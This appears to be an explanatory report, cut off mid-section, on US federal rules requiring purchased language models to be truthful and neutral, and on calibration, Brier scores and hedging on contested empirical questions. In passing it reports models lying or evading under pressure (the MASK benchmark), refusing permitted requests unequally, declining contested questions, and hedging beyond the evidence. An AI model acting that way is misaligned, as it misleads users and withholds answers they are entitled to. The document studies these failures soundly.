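# Government neutrality requirements for AI and honesty on contested empirical questions

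## What the federal rules require

In July 2025 President Trump issued an executive order requiring the large language models that the United States government buys to be both truthful and ideologically neutral. The White House budget office, the government's central purchasing agency and the Pentagon have since turned the order into guidance and contract language. The rules bind federal buyers and, through contracts, the companies that sell to them, including the makers of the chatbots the public uses. The two requirements can conflict when the political parties disagree on a question but the evidence strongly favours one answer, because a model that gives that answer may look partisan to the side that rejects it. How serious the conflict is depends first on the wording of the rules.

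### Language models and government purchasing

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers shape its answers at several points. In pre-training, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, to fit a vast body of text, so their choice of text affects which claims the model learns. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using example answers and ratings of the model's own attempts. A developer who tells raters to reward hedging on political subjects will tend to get a model that hedges on those subjects. Other measures don't change the weights. A system prompt is written instructions that the developer or seller places before the user's question, usually hidden from the user. Filters are separate programs that block certain requests or answers. Many products also look up documents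 and give the model extracts from them, which is called retrieval-augmented generation.

How far a government condition spreads depends on whether a company meets it by changing system prompts and filters or by changing the model's weights. System prompts and filters are easy to change for one customer, so a company can write special instructions for federal agencies and leave its public chatbot as it was. Weights are expensive to produce, and a developer normally serves many customers from the same set. If a company changes its training to please a federal buyer, the change therefore reaches everyone else who uses the model.

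Contracts can also extend the condition to companies that don't sell directly to the government. Agencies often buy from resellers and integrators, not from the developer. In June 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, proposed a contract clause on LLMs that would have applied its duties to the whole supply chain. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026) pointed out in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* that these duties would have reached developers who may not be party to the main contract.

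### Executive Order 14319

The requirement begins with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Its stated premise is that ideological bias makes models less accurate. Under the order, the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" in the private market, but it must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an agenda.

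The order singles out one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and lists what DEI includes in AI: suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating how races and sexes are represented in outputs, discrimination, and the "incorporation of concepts" such as critical race theory, unconscious bias and systemic racism. Distorting a fact about race is untruthful, so it would be wrong even without a neutrality rule. Incorporating a concept is not necessarily untruthful, because a model has to use a concept to answer factual questions about it. "Unconscious bias" names a hypothesis in psychology, and researchers disagree about how well their tests measure it and how much it affects behaviour. "Systemic racism" combines claims about measurable disparities with claims about causes and about justice. The order gives developers no way to distinguish a model that reports the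 evidence on these subjects from one that has adopted the ideology.

The drafters cite three incidents as examples, without naming the models. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures users asked for. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but complied for other races. A third said that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The altered pictures are factual errors, the refusal is unequal treatment of matching requests, and the remark about the apocalypse is a moral judgment that few people in either party would share. In none of these cases does a well-supported factual answer favor one party, so the drafters could treat truth and neutrality as a single goal.

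Section 3 of the order directs agency heads to buy only LLMs "developed in accordance with" two Unbiased AI Principles. The truth-seeking principle applies to a model's output, which must be truthful when a user asks for factual information or analysis. The model must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". This requirement to acknowledge uncertainty depends on the state of the reliable information, and the principle does not mention political disagreement. Where reliable information is ample and consistent, the principle gives a model no reason to hedge, even if the political parties fiercely dispute the point. The order does not define what makes information reliable.

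The ideological neutrality principle has two sentences, one about models and one about developers. Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and may not "manipulate responses" to favour an ideological dogma such as DEI. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompted those judgments or they are otherwise "readily accessible" to the user.

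The sentence about developers covers only intentional slanting. If a model leans one way because of the text it learned from, and nobody meant it to, the developer has not broken that rule. The sentence about models has no such limit on its face, since "neutral" describes the product. But "manipulate" suggests purpose, because people ordinarily manipulate things deliberately, and a program has purposes only in a loose sense. An agency could read the sentence about models as a standard for outputs, which a model might fail by accident, or as a second ban on deliberate slanting, and the text does not settle which reading is right.

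The exception for users changes the rule a good deal. It covers judgments that the user prompts, such as those in a one-sided campaign speech the user asked for. It also covers judgments that are "readily accessible" to the user, and section 4 of the order helps to explain that phrase. There the White House instructed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies spend and manage, to let vendors comply by being "transparent about ideological judgments". They could do this by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. On this reading, a developer may build in an ideological judgment as long as users can easily find out about it, and the ban becomes closer to a duty of disclosure. An openly progressive or conservative model with a published system prompt would satisfy the sentence about developers, but it is hard to see how it could satisfy the sentence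 about neutral, nonpartisan tools.

Section 2 of the order defines "agency", "agency head", "LLM" and "national security system". It does not define "neutral", "nonpartisan", "ideological", "dogma" or "truthful", and DEI is the only dogma it names. The order also does not rank the two principles, so a vendor who expects an agency to see a truthful answer as partisan has no guidance on which principle prevails. This uncertainty can cost the vendor money. Every new contract must require the model to comply with both principles, and if an agency ends a contract for noncompliance after a reasonable period to fix the problem, the vendor must pay to remove the system.

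### OMB memorandum M-26-04

The order gave OMB 120 days, until 20 November 2025, to write guidance. Russell Vought, the director of OMB, issued it three weeks late, on 11 December, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memorandum repeats both principles almost word for word, including the exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see, and cuts only the phrase "such as DEI". The order is still in force and still includes that phrase, but procurement staff work from the memorandum, which gives no example of a dogma.

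The memorandum covers any LLM that an agency procures, however the agency plans to use or modify it. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply the guidance there where practicable. The memorandum also excludes AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration and models that an agency takes under a free open-source licence, although agencies should still check the open-source models against the principles before using them. For image, voice and other generators, agencies are to use the guidance where practicable when deciding which documents to request. The order's operative duties concern LLMs, although two of the three incidents it gives as examples involved pictures.

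Most of the memorandum is about paperwork. In every solicitation for an LLM an agency must ask for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer separates proper from improper uses;
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises training, known risks and test scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

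This minimum list does not require vendors to test for political bias. An agency that wants more assurance may ask for what the memorandum calls enhanced transparency. It can request an account of training steps that affect factual accuracy, the system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the use of red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad outputs). It can also ask about training done abroad and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. For evaluation, Vought suggested asking for results from bias tests, such as those using pairs of prompts on political topics, and benchmark scores for honesty or accuracy on both ambiguous and straightforward questions. Agencies should avoid demanding model weights where they can.

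The enhanced list goes further than the order in one respect. Agencies may ask how system prompts guide a model when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation", while the order tied the acknowledgement of uncertainty to the first two conditions only. The third condition is looser and fits questions of value, on which informed people can differ without any gap in the evidence. A vendor could also stretch it to cover a factual question that partisans interpret differently, and so treat the dispute itself as a reason to hedge. The phrase creates no duty to hedge, because it appears in a list of documents an agency may request, but vendors can infer from it what a careful system prompt should address.

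Disclosure works fairly well for checking a rule about intention, because an agency can read the system prompts, rater instructions and filter settings where a deliberate slant would leave traces. It works less well for a rule about outputs, because a model can give slanted or false answers even when those documents show no slant. The memorandum sets no pass mark, lists no test questions and does not define a neutral answer. Vought acknowledged that the two principles will not always matter equally, and that truth-seeking is likely to be more relevant than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

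Agencies had to include the contract terms in new solicitations immediately. They had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement procedures and give their staff a way to report violations. They should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. Agencies should mark the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, which supports ending a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, two years after its date, unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The executive order has no expiry date.

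### Three versions of the GSA clause

GSA had to write contract language that a contractor could sign. On 6 March 2026, it published a draft for its schedule contracts, the standing agreements through which agencies order goods and services on terms set in advance. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), dealt mostly with data protection and ownership and put the Unbiased AI Principles in a paragraph near the end.

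After criticism from industry, GSA published a second draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), with comments due by 3 August. Two law firm accounts explain how the June wording differed. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* quotes the neutrality paragraph at length, and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the drafts.

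The third version appeared at the end of September and took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), an article in the trade publication FedScoop, reported its wording. GSA issued it as a class deviation under memorandum RGO-2026-01. An earlier release of that memorandum, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), explains that GSA's contracting staff must follow the deviation in place of the codified regulation, and that formal rulemaking with public comment comes later.

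| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | October 2026 clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort the contractor owes | "commercial efforts to ensure" | "ensure" | "reasonable efforts" |
| Factual answers | Must be truthful; priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity | Same | Must "respond" to factual prompts; priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Uncertainty | Acknowledge it where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Same | Same |
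| Neutral, nonpartisan tool | Required, with DEI as the example of a dogma | Required, with no example | Dropped |
| Partisan or ideological judgments | Contractor must not "intentionally encode" them | Contractor must not "intentionally introduce or embed" them, by a list of methods | Dropped |

In March, GSA copied the order's principles but made two important changes. First, it replaced "developers" with "the Contractor". A contractor may be a reseller that had no part in training the model, so testing the reseller's intentions could miss the people who made the relevant choices. Another paragraph partly closes that gap by making the contractor answerable for its suppliers. Second, GSA left out the exception for judgments that are prompted by or readily accessible to the user, so vendors could not comply by disclosing their judgments, as they could under the order.

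Under the March draft's licence terms, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs" based on the contractor's or supplier's own discretionary policies. A company that had its model decline contested political questions, a common way to avoid taking sides, might have broken this term. Pullin and colleagues report that the term had been removed by June.

On neutrality and truthfulness, though, the June draft was the strictest of the three. It deleted "commercial efforts", so the contractor had to ensure that the model complied. Pullin and colleagues single this out as the one area where GSA had tightened its terms. The ban on ideological judgments still depended on intention, but the draft now gave examples of how a contractor might embed them, quoted by Venable: "training data selection, fine-tuning", retrieval sources, system prompts and "other configuration methods". These examples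 can conflict with the truth-seeking principle. A developer who gives scientific journals more weight than anonymous forum posts is deliberately selecting training data to prioritize scientific inquiry. If a political party distrusts the journals on some question, one of its officials could say the same choice embeds an ideological judgment. The June draft included no test for settling such a dispute.

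By October GSA had removed the list of principles, the neutral-tool sentence and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. The remaining duty, as Will quotes it, is to use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" so that it responds to requests for factual information or analysis and gives priority to accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. GSA also dropped the word "truthful" from this duty. That probably matters little, since the duty still covers accuracy and a contractor must still report within seven days any material change that degrades the truthfulness of outputs. GSA shortened "historical accuracy" to "accuracy", which is broader and fits ordinary factual questions better.

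The new sentence goes on "and must acknowledge uncertainty", which makes the contractor the subject of "must", though the drafters surely meant the model. It is unclear whether reasonable efforts are enough here too or whether the duty to acknowledge uncertainty is absolute.

Some of the neutrality requirement remains in the clause. Will (2026) found in a second report, *'Hallelujah'*, that contractors must still hand over, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to "unbiased AI principles", although the clause no longer lists those principles and contractors must look them up in the executive order. The government also keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", among other things, and to suspend their use. The word "unsolicited" resembles the order's exception for content the user prompts, and the phrase refers only to outputs, not to intent. A contractor's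 express duty is now to make an effort to provide factual answers, but the government may still test the outputs for ideology. Neither this version of the clause nor the order defines "ideological".

The October wording also fits OMB's guidance more closely than it fits the order. Vought's memorandum calls for requirements "addressing compliance" with the principles, and a duty to supply documents on request can plausibly count as one. The order calls for contract terms "requiring that the procured LLM comply with" the principles, and that duty is harder to read as a requirement that the model itself be neutral. The order instructs the head of each agency, so an agency that reads it strictly may decide to add terms of its own.

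The clause's scope also changed. The June draft excluded LLMs embedded in common commercial products such as word processors. According to the law firm Wiley's October 2026 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the final version covers chatbots, agents and LLM-enabled document or productivity tools if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. It excludes tools that contractors use only internally. GSA planned to add the clause to its schedule contracts on 6 November 2026. The later rulemaking could change the wording again.

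### The Pentagon's templates

The day after GSA's pared-back clause took effect, the Pentagon took the opposite approach. In a memorandum of 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, who is in charge of defence contracting policy, told acquisition leaders that compliance with the order and with M-26-04 is mandatory. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates that came with the memorandum. The first is a form on which the office that needs the model selects how much transparency to demand. The second is standard solicitation language listing the documents a vendor must provide. The third is contract language for the statement of work that turns the principles into terms the department can enforce.

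Military buyers may adapt all three to the context and risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same model to a civilian agency through GSA and directly to the Army may therefore sign two different promises, one to make reasonable efforts at factual answers and another to comply with both principles. Harper also reports advice that contracts should define their key terms. The White House, OMB and GSA all left the meaning of "neutral" and "ideological" open, so if contracting offices follow that advice, the definitions could differ from one purchase to the next.

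## Honesty, calibration and the cost of hedging

The truth-seeking principle does not define "truthful" or give a measure of how much uncertainty a model should express. Both gaps matter on politically contested questions, because a developer who fears looking partisan can make a model hedge far more than the evidence warrants without making it state anything false.

### Truth, honesty and misleading answers

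A statement is true if the world is as the statement describes it, whatever the speaker knew or intended. A tester can check whether a model's answers are true by comparing them with the facts.

An honest speaker reports what their information supports, and can still be wrong. If an agency's chatbot retrieves an outdated table and repeats the unemployment rate in it, the answer is false but honest. A model is dishonest if it calls a question wide open because its system prompt requires it, when it would otherwise give one answer a probability of 90%. The reply is dishonest even if that answer later turns out to be wrong.

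Testers can't directly observe what a model believes, so *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test for lying in language models, uses one prompt to elicit the model's belief and another to pressure it to state something else. The benchmark counts a conflict between the two answers as a lie. It scores accuracy separately, by comparing the belief with the truth. Larger models were more accurate but not reliably more honest. The scoring has a gap that matters for political questions, because it records evasion under pressure but does not count it as a lie. A model that evaded every contested question would therefore get a perfect honesty score.

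Researchers disagree about how to define honesty in a model. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls it "operationally undefined" where researchers have no insight into what, if anything, a model assesses to be true. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) defines it as the capacity to state both what one believes and what is factually accurate, so even a sincere mistake counts as a failure of honesty. The choice of definition can change a vendor's results substantially. When *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) scored accuracy and honesty separately under adversarial prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 86% for accuracy and 69% for honesty. Vought's memorandum suggests that agencies ask for benchmark scores on honesty or accuracy, apparently treating either as sufficient.

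An answer can be true and honest in every sentence and still mislead through what the writer chooses to include and stress. "Some scientists doubt this" is true of almost any finding. Haigh, Birch and Pollet (2020), in *Does 'Scientists believe…' imply 'All scientists believe...'?*, explain this using the philosopher Paul Grice's rule of conversation that speakers should give the most helpful amount of information. Someone who writes "experts think" about a tiny minority's view says something true but breaks that rule, because "a few experts" would tell the reader more. A test for misleading answers therefore has to compare what the reader believes afterwards with what the evidence supports, and probabilities make that comparison exact.

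### Calibration and the Brier score

Write *p* for the probability a model gives to a claim, and *y* for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value of *p* it uses, that fraction of the claims is true:

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

If a model is perfectly calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the claims to which it assigns an 80% probability are true. Researchers often summarise miscalibration as the expected calibration error. They sort the claims into bins by stated probability, find the gap in each bin between the average probability and the fraction of claims that are true, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it.

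The Brier score works claim by claim and needs no bins. For *N* claims it is

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. To see what the score rewards, suppose a model's real probability for a claim is *q*, but it reports *p*. With probability *q* the claim is true and the penalty is (1 − *p*)². Otherwise the penalty is *p*². The expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

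The first term on the right comes from the model's own uncertainty about the claim, and the model can't change it. The second term is the penalty for reporting anything other than *q*, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

For a claim that is 90% probable, reporting 0.9 has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. Reporting 0.5 scores 0.25 whichever way the claim turns out, and reporting complete certainty has an expected score of 0.10. Reporting 0.5 therefore adds sixteen times as much penalty here as reporting certainty does, because 0.5 is four times as far from 0.9 as 1 is, and the score squares that distance.

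Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. The Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast *p* and the outcome *y*, has this property, but many natural-looking rules don't. If a tester penalises the unsquared distance instead, a model that is 90% sure has an expected penalty of 0.18 for reporting 0.9 and only 0.10 for reporting 1, so it does best by exaggerating. A rule that gave credit for any sign of balance would instead push reports towards 0.5.

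A good Brier score requires both knowledge and candour. A model that assigns 50% to a well-supported claim gets the same penalty whether it lacks the evidence or has it and conceals it. To tell the two cases apart, a tester has to question the same model under different conditions, as in the MASK benchmark.

### Why calibration is not enough

In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the general point that calibrated forecasts are easy to produce if they don't have to be informative. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, note that a language model could likewise give its overall accuracy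 as its confidence in every answer. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence scores wouldn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

This trick is even easier on a political test. A tester might pair every claim with its negation so that neither side's wording has an advantage. Exactly half the statements are then true, so a model that answers 50% to all of them is perfectly calibrated even if it knows nothing about the claims.

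In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that expose this. Group the claims by the probability the model gave. Let *P<sub>k</sub>* be the probability in group *k*, *n<sub>k</sub>* the number of claims in the group, *f<sub>k</sub>* the fraction of them that are true, and *f* the fraction of all claims that are true. Then

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \; - \; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(f_k - f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \; + \; \underbrace{f(1-f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

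Reliability measures calibration error, so a smaller value is better despite the name. Resolution measures how much the model's groups differ in how often their claims are true, and a larger value improves the score. Uncertainty depends only on the test. Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* explains resolution more plainly. The model's calibration is first corrected by replacing each probability with the fraction of claims that were true when the model gave it. Resolution is then how much better the corrected forecasts score than giving the overall average every time.

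Suppose a test has 100 claims and their 100 negations. In each pair the evidence favours one statement, and the favoured statement is true in 90 of the 100 pairs. Four models could score as follows:

| Probability given to favoured / unfavoured statement | Reliability (error) | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 100% / 0% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
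| 60% / 40% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The 50% model has no calibration error but the worst Brier score. The 60% model is badly calibrated, but its answers still separate strong claims from weak ones, and a user who learned that the claims it rates at 60% are true 90% of the time could recover all the information in its answers. Zhu and Ebert, who write on checking weather forecasts, make the general point that statistical correction can repair reliability afterwards but can't add resolution.

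A good average can also hide selective hedging. Suppose the tester adds 200 uncontested statements, built the same way, and a model answers 90% or 10% on those but 50% on every politically contested statement. Its calibration error over the whole test is still zero, and its Brier score is 0.17, which might be mistaken for ordinary ignorance. The tester would find the hedging only by scoring the contested statements separately and checking their resolution. A fuller test would also score each political side's claims separately.

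Testers also need a rule for scoring refusals, because if they leave refusals out, a model can improve its average by declining questions that are hard for it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on four-option questions, scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence. The equivalent for a true-or-false claim is 50%, which treats a refusal as giving no information.

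### What readers take from a hedge

Chatbots mostly answer in words, so the probability a user takes away depends on how they read phrases such as "possible" and "very likely". *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, finds that "very likely" averages 84%, also with wide variation. For the claim that is 90% probable, a reader who takes "very likely" as 84% has almost the same expected Brier score as one who is told 90%, but a reader who takes "possible" as 42% has an expected score of 0.32, worse than if the model had stated 50%.

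Official bodies have tried to fix the meanings of probability phrases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities of 90% or more, as *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* sets out. Readers don't follow the scale closely, and *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, from the European Food Safety Authority, reports that showing them the conversion table helps only slightly. It also reports that people consistently underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. So when the evidence strongly favors one side, even a well-chosen phrase tends to leave readers with an estimate too close to 50%.

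Phrases about experts convey probabilities less directly, because readers infer them from the share of experts they imagine on each side. "Experts disagree" is true whether 3 in 100 dissent or 50 do. Haigh and colleagues asked 351 people what share of the relevant experts a phrase such as "Scientists say" refers to. The average answer was 54%, and about 61% in a second study, but answers varied widely between readers.

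Stronger wording may not help much. Myers, Maibach and colleagues (2015), in *Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement*, showed 1,116 American adults a mock news page with an advertisement about climate scientists. People who saw a mobile phone advertisement instead guessed that 63% of climate scientists had concluded that human-caused climate change is happening. The figure in surveys is about 97%. Those who read that "an overwhelming majority" agreed guessed 62%, while those who read "97.5%" guessed 78%. Numbers raised the estimates of liberals and conservatives about equally. If "an overwhelming majority" leaves readers at 62%, "experts disagree" seems unlikely to leave them any higher. Even exact figures may not be enough if an answer also presents the dissenters' views, as the psychologist Derek Koehler told Pacific Standard in *Consensus Is No Match for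 False Balance*.

A hedge also affects how far readers trust the source, and the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* (Gretton and Mastroianni, 2025), a review for health officials, found that admitting a gap in knowledge, such as a small sample, usually does not reduce trust and sometimes increases it, while reporting disagreement among researchers often reduces it. So where the evidence is thin, a model does better to name the gap than to say "experts disagree". Naming the gap also fits the wording of the truth-seeking principle.

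Vague hedges can make a claim less credible and less informative. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate research findings in different wordings, and they rated hedged versions slightly less credible than plain ones. One participant complained that a sentence with "might" was "guarded to a point where it avoids stating anything at all". Yet when the researchers asked how best to report a single significant result, 64% chose "this study suggests", which tells the reader where the claim comes from.

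Hedging helps when it reflects the model's own probability that its answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had people read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate the chance that the answer was right. With the default explanations people guessed too high, and longer explanations raised their confidence without any gain in accuracy. When the researchers matched the wording to the model's internal probability, readers' estimates moved closer to the truth and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models tested, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are now old, but the result is mainly about how readers respond to explanations.

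Models don't necessarily use hedging words such as "likely" as people do. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled the probabilities that people attach to 115 phrases and used them to score the hedges of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1. In seven of eight combinations of model and test, these probabilities helped predict which answers were right. On one set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4o's hedges predicted this worse than chance. A developer can't assume that a model instructed to write "likely" will use it where a reader would expect it.

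### How well models' confidence matches their accuracy

When researchers ask language models to state their confidence as a number instead of a phrase, the number is usually too high. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including trivia, science and legal reasoning. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap between confidence and accuracy depended heavily on difficulty. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, average confidence was 34% and the real chance of success was 10%. On the science and reading questions, which were easy for the models, nearly all of them were underconfident.

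People show the same pattern. A blanket instruction to sound less sure would therefore improve calibration on hard questions and worsen it on easy ones. A politically contested question with lopsided evidence may well be easy for a model that has read the evidence. This is an inference from other subjects, since none of these question sets was designed around political disputes.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues found a wide spread among somewhat newer models. A model that guessed at random on their four-option questions and stated 25% would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. One volunteer is a thin basis for comparing models with people, but the differences between models are too large to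 dismiss. A vendor's general claim that language models are, or aren't, well calibrated therefore tells an agency little about the model it is buying.

A model's stated confidence can even differ from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. On a multiple-choice test, researchers can measure the probability that the model assigns to each option as its next word. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compared these probabilities with stated confidence in small open models on a hard ten-option test. Stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by the probabilities. If those probabilities are a fair proxy for what the model's information supports, the second gap is a failure of honesty as well as of knowledge.

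On open research problems, a model's forecasts of its own success can be far too high and still help predict which problems it will solve. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra picked open conjectures in geometry that it gave at least a 50% chance of resolving, then tried to resolve them. Over 87 valid problems, its average forecast was 62%, and it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351 (lower is better). Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and answering 10% every time about 0.09. Letting the model choose the problems probably made its overconfidence worse, since it would tend to pick the ones it had overrated. Even so, about 71% of the time, a problem it solved had a higher forecast than one it failed to solve, where chance would give 50%.

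Training can produce the opposite failure. Wang and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for correct answers minus the Brier penalty on its stated confidence. Calibration error fell, but the model got no better at giving its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones. Such training reinforces only the confidence values a model already produces, and the open models they examined put fewer than 5% of their answers below 50% confidence before training began. The model mostly learned to move between a few high values until its average confidence matched its accuracy. Wang and colleagues improved both measures by first fine-tuning the model on examples spread evenly across the range of confidence. A developer who trained a model to sound less sure about politics and checked only its average confidence could miss the same problem, because the average could look right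 while the model still gave strong and weak claims much the same probability.

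## When a question is empirical, and when it is contested

A Brier score compares a stated probability with an outcome, so a tester can use it only on claims that are true or false, such as "Unemployment rose last year." "The government should have done more about it" is a value judgment, and a tester who marked a model wrong for rejecting it would mostly be recording the tester's own politics. Political questions often combine the two kinds of claim. To judge whether a model hedged too much, a tester has to isolate the factual part and then find out whether the evidence leaves it in doubt or people dispute it even though the evidence is clear.

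### Splitting a mixed question

The answer to an empirical question depends on how the world is. An evaluative question asks what is good, right or worth doing. A mixed question is both empirical and evaluative, often because of a single word. Elliott, in *Arguments against the Value-Free Ideal*, gives the example of the hypothesis that people with several friends have greater well-being than people with none. A researcher can count friends, but she has to decide what well-being consists of before she can measure it, and that decision is partly about values.

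"Does immigration harm the country?" is mixed in several places. It contains at least these questions:

- What does immigration do to wages, prices, public budgets, crime and rents? (empirical)
- Which immigrants, how many, over what period, and compared with what alternative? (a matter of making the question precise)
- Whose welfare counts as the country's: citizens only, all residents, or the immigrants too? (evaluative)
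- How much should a loss to one group count against a gain to another? (evaluative)

Some of the empirical parts have stronger answers than others. In 2016 a panel of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that immigration has very little effect on the overall wages of native-born workers over ten years or more. The losses it found fell mostly on earlier immigrants and on native-born workers who had not finished high school.

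People who accept the same figures can still disagree about whether immigration is harmful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rise in immigration makes 90 million people $100 a year better off and 5 million poorer people $1,000 a year worse off. The gains total $9 billion and the losses $5 billion, so someone who simply adds up dollars finds a net benefit. Someone who gives the poorer group's losses triple weight counts them as $15 billion and finds a net harm. A plain yes or no depends on such weights, even when they are unstated. A model does better to give the effects, with its confidence in each, and explain which value judgments would lead to a yes or a no.

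Splitting doesn't remove values altogether. Elliott notes that an economist who carefully ties a claim to one definition of gross domestic product may still have made a value-laden choice by using that measure instead of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Likewise, a model that reports only average wages, or only the wages of people who left school early, can favour one side even when its figures are accurate. This is a reason to report more than one measure, but it doesn't make the measurements matters of opinion.

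The opposite mistake is to treat a factual question as a question of values because it comes up in political arguments. Diana Hess, who studies how teachers handle political issues, told the education magazine Kappan in 2017 that whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question. A model that declines to "take a position" on either question wrongly treats the first as open.

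### Three senses of "contested"

A question can be contested because the public disagrees about it, because the experts disagree, or because the evidence is inconclusive. Any one of these often occurs without the others.

The philosopher of education Emily Robertson separates some of the combinations using conditions she traces to a 1937 lecture by the psychologist Edward Thorndike. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog's *The Epistemic Criterion* lists four: there must be a dispute, the parties must be fairly competent to judge it, it must be persistent and emotional, and it must concern the public. The controversy is at its maximum when all four hold. The competence condition fails when much of the public rejects what the experts accept, and a quarrel confined to specialists lacks the emotional and public elements.

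Inconclusive evidence is different from disagreement among experts. The evidence on whether there is life in other galaxies is inconclusive, but astronomers largely agree that nobody knows. Experts can also stay divided after the evidence has become strong. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, suggests that Darwin's theory of evolution already counted as knowledge while the scientists of his day were still divided over it. Expert agreement is therefore a fallible sign of where the evidence points, since experts can also share blind spots and political leanings. Still, it is often the best guide available to people who can't assess the studies themselves.

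### What teachers should present as open

Philosophers of education have argued for half a century about when a teacher should present a question as open. They call teaching directive if the teacher intends to persuade students that an answer is right, and nondirective if she doesn't. They have proposed three main criteria for choosing between the two.

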